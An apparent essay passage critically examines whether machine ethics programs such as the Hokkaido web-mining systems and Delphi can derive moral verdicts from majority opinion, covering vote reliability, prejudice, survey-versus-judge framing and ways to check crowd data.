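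Under the theorem, a majority's reliability depends on its lead, not on its share of the votes, which the Hokkaido programs use. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a majority is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*d*, where *d* is the number of votes by which it leads. With 13 negative matches out of 18, *d* is 8. At *p* = 0.6, the odds are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%. At *p* = 0.4, the same lead gives the majority only a 4% chance of being right.

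It is doubtful whether these calculations apply to moral verdicts. A blogger who writes that he was happy after deceiving somebody is reporting a feeling, not judging whether deceit is right. And nobody can measure *p* without already knowing the correct moral answers.

Talat and colleagues develop this objection with Francis Galton's account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Galton could check the average against the ox's measured weight, but no measurement can settle a moral question. They therefore call it a category error to treat the two kinds of question alike.

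Jiang and colleagues reply with the similar example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are objective moral truths, averaging many people's judgements may bring us closer to them. If morality is a human construction, people construct it from these judgements. Jiang and colleagues don't choose between the two views, and they are right that collecting judgements can be useful on either. But to justify averaging, someone who believes in moral truth must also believe that people are right more often than not and that their errors are mostly independent. Errors are not independent when they come from a prejudice that people learn from one another.

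### The case for starting from what people approve

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) defend the descriptive approach partly on practical grounds. They consider a philosophical theory of little use to machine ethics until someone shows how to build it. They also think machines avoid an old objection to Socrates's claim that whoever knows what is right will do it. People may know what is right and still act selfishly, but a machine has no selfish desires, so the remaining task is to teach it right from wrong.

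They base the content of that teaching on Aristotle's description of the good as what everybody desires. They recognise that values differ even between neighbours, but expect every major religion and philosophical system to have a rule such as "do not kill", and only the reasons for it to differ. They also treat conscience as an estimate of what other people would think. They quote the seventeenth-century clergyman Jeremy Taylor to this effect and cite research showing that children develop a conscience by learning other people's emotional patterns. If that is how people acquire a conscience, a program that collects other people's reactions imitates a natural process.

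The argument from shared rules is weaker than it looks, because a rule's exceptions depend on the reasons behind it. Two traditions that both forbid killing may disagree about war, execution and self-defence, and a machine needs guidance on such cases far more than on the general rule. The account of conscience explains how people come to feel guilty but doesn't show that they feel guilty about the right things. For example, a child raised among thieves may feel guilty about informing on them.

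Jiang and colleagues also argue that it is not scientists' role to choose moral principles for everyone else. People have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who program a set of them impose their own choices. This is a serious argument in favour of asking the public, but researchers who do so still choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

Komuda and colleagues plan to start with a program that suggests reconsidering an act, without claiming that it has the right to judge the act, and to build an agent only later. They also argue that a self-driving car needs only the rule "avoid collisions", not an understanding that collisions hurt people. This is sensible engineering, but it hardly supports consulting the crowd, because the rule comes from a designer who has already decided that collisions are bad.

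### From "people disapprove" to "it is wrong"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that facts about what people do or think cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. The fact that people make such remarks doesn't imply that a machine should make them.

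The Hokkaido method can avoid this logical gap if it states its assumption openly:

1. Most people who write about stealing report bad results.
2. A robot ought not to do things that most writers report bad results from.
3. Therefore, a robot ought not to steal.

The conclusion now follows, but the second premise is a moral claim. Kim and colleagues accept that such a premise can close the gap, and ask what justifies it. Rzepka and Araki answer that most people judge others correctly. Blogs cannot confirm this, however many are collected, because checking it would require some other way of knowing which judgements are correct.

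Replacing the crowd with experts doesn't solve the problem, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They therefore want a machine to use principles that people have justified by argument, and to use observation only to establish facts. From each principle they derive propositions to test a plan of action, and the plan is ethical only if these propositions are true.

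For example, a robot might plan to vacuum whenever the floor is dirty, even at night. A principle about people's welfare might yield the test proposition that vacuuming at night does not leave people worse off than waiting until morning. Blogs about being woken by noise are good evidence against this proposition. On this view, web mining supplies evidence from the crowd about consequences, and the principle determines their moral weight. Reporting bias would still distort the evidence, and somebody would still have to choose the principles, which brings back the objection that scientists should not impose their own.

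Talat and colleagues also object that majority opinion can be prejudiced. In much of Europe, prejudice against Roma people is common, and in some areas most people share it. A program that learned from the average opinion there could learn to discriminate. Slavery once had wide support in the United States, and people changed such views by disagreeing with them in public. Talat and colleagues describe a model that turns majority opinion into verdicts as "populism without democracy", and conclude that ethics requires a right to contest the prevailing view.

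The people who build and use a moral reasoning program have to answer for its harmful verdicts, since the program can't. Online workers supplied the judgements behind Delphi but had no control over how it combined them, and bloggers whose posts are mined have even less control because they never agreed to judge anything. Calling the verdict the voice of the people may make the builders' and users' responsibility less obvious.

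The objection about contesting verdicts is weaker against a program that shows its evidence, because a user can reject a verdict that rests on irrelevant sentences. But if the sentences are relevant and most of the writers are prejudiced, the user can only point out that the writers are wrong, and the program cannot take that into account.

### Survey or judge

Jiang and colleagues want users to understand a Delphi answer such as "it's bad" as "people think it's bad", and they deny that Delphi tells people what they ought to do. They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They also oppose using Delphi for real decisions.

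The comparison is fair to what Jiang and colleagues intended, but not to the form of Delphi's answers. The World Values Survey shows how many people in each country hold a view, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong" and leaves out the share who disagree. An answer such as "about 70% of the workers we asked called this wrong" would be much closer to a survey. Jiang and colleagues' goals for future work include answers that show the spread of opinion.

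Delphi is not the only such case. Vida and colleagues list eleven publications that claim to rest on descriptive or applied ethics but use models to judge new situations morally. They include Yamamoto and Hagiwara's Japanese system, *Social Chemistry 101* and the ETHICS benchmark. Two thirds of the 92 publications in their survey don't define the moral terms they use, which makes it easy to move from one kind of claim to the other.

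Talat and colleagues also argue that a diverse set of judgements can't produce one consistent moral view, because the judgements conflict. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, as scientists do with conflicting measurements. This is correct as a general point, but philosophers give reasons for rejecting an intuition, while a majority vote discards the minority's view regardless of its reasons. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way these philosophical methods require.

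Delphi's developers do not treat popular opinion as final, as their own tests show. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to test Delphi on about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in roughly 105 statements (1.3%), but the rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or social class. With the wording changed to say that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so part of the problem was that Delphi treated the original statements as descriptions of the world as it is.

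The researchers then had workers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many of them about gender, race and other identities. After they retrained Delphi, its failure rate on the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This shows that developers can reduce a prejudice once they have decided that it is one. The researchers decided this by appealing to the Declaration, which, they note, prohibits slavery regardless of what supporters of slavery think.

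### Ways to doubt the crowd

Rzepka and Araki also planned for their program to run a second round of searches, comparing the crowd's claims with trustworthy sources such as highly cited research papers, mainly to guard against conspiracy theories and other mass delusions. Combining results from several languages would be another safeguard. They also discuss programs that read legal texts.

Each source can correct a different kind of mistake. Research papers could show that a popular remedy for burns is harmful, but they can't establish whether revenge is wrong. Laws forbid lynching even when a community supports it, but they once permitted slavery. Text in other languages can show that a supposed moral rule is a local custom, though several cultures may share a prejudice. A multilingual search would also find disagreements it could not resolve, such as the one Rzepka and Araki mention, in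 which some groups regarded Osama bin Laden as a hero while others wanted him to die.

A cautious program could stop and ask a person whenever any of these sources flagged an act as harmful. Suppose there are three sources with independent errors, and each flags half of the harmful acts the crowd has wrongly approved. Together they would catch 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of those acts. If each source also flagged 10% of harmless acts, the program would stop for 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. That may be acceptable for an adviser, but it would be tiresome in a robot that cleans a kitchen. The alternative is to give one source priority over the others, and choosing that source is another moral decision.

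### What better data could settle

Researchers could measure much of what makes the crowd unreliable. They could ask a sample of people to keep diaries of everyday acts and their results, then compare the diaries with what the same people post online. This would give an estimate of *r* for each kind of act, though rare and criminal acts would be hard to study. They could also ask a representative sample of the population the program's queries and measure how often the majority answer differs from the verdict based on blogs. To test whether matching sentences are independent, they could count the separate events and original sources behind a hundred of them.

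If the blogs did badly in these tests, we would have good reason not to use them as evidence of what happens or what people believe. But the objection about Roma people would remain even if the blogs did well, because a perfectly accurate survey of a prejudiced town would include its prejudice. A better sample can even make a verdict worse if the people it adds are more prejudiced than those who already write blogs.

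Even an accurate survey depends on a decision about whose answers to count. A poll of slave owners would have given very different results from one that included the people they enslaved, and no poll could have determined which one to hold.
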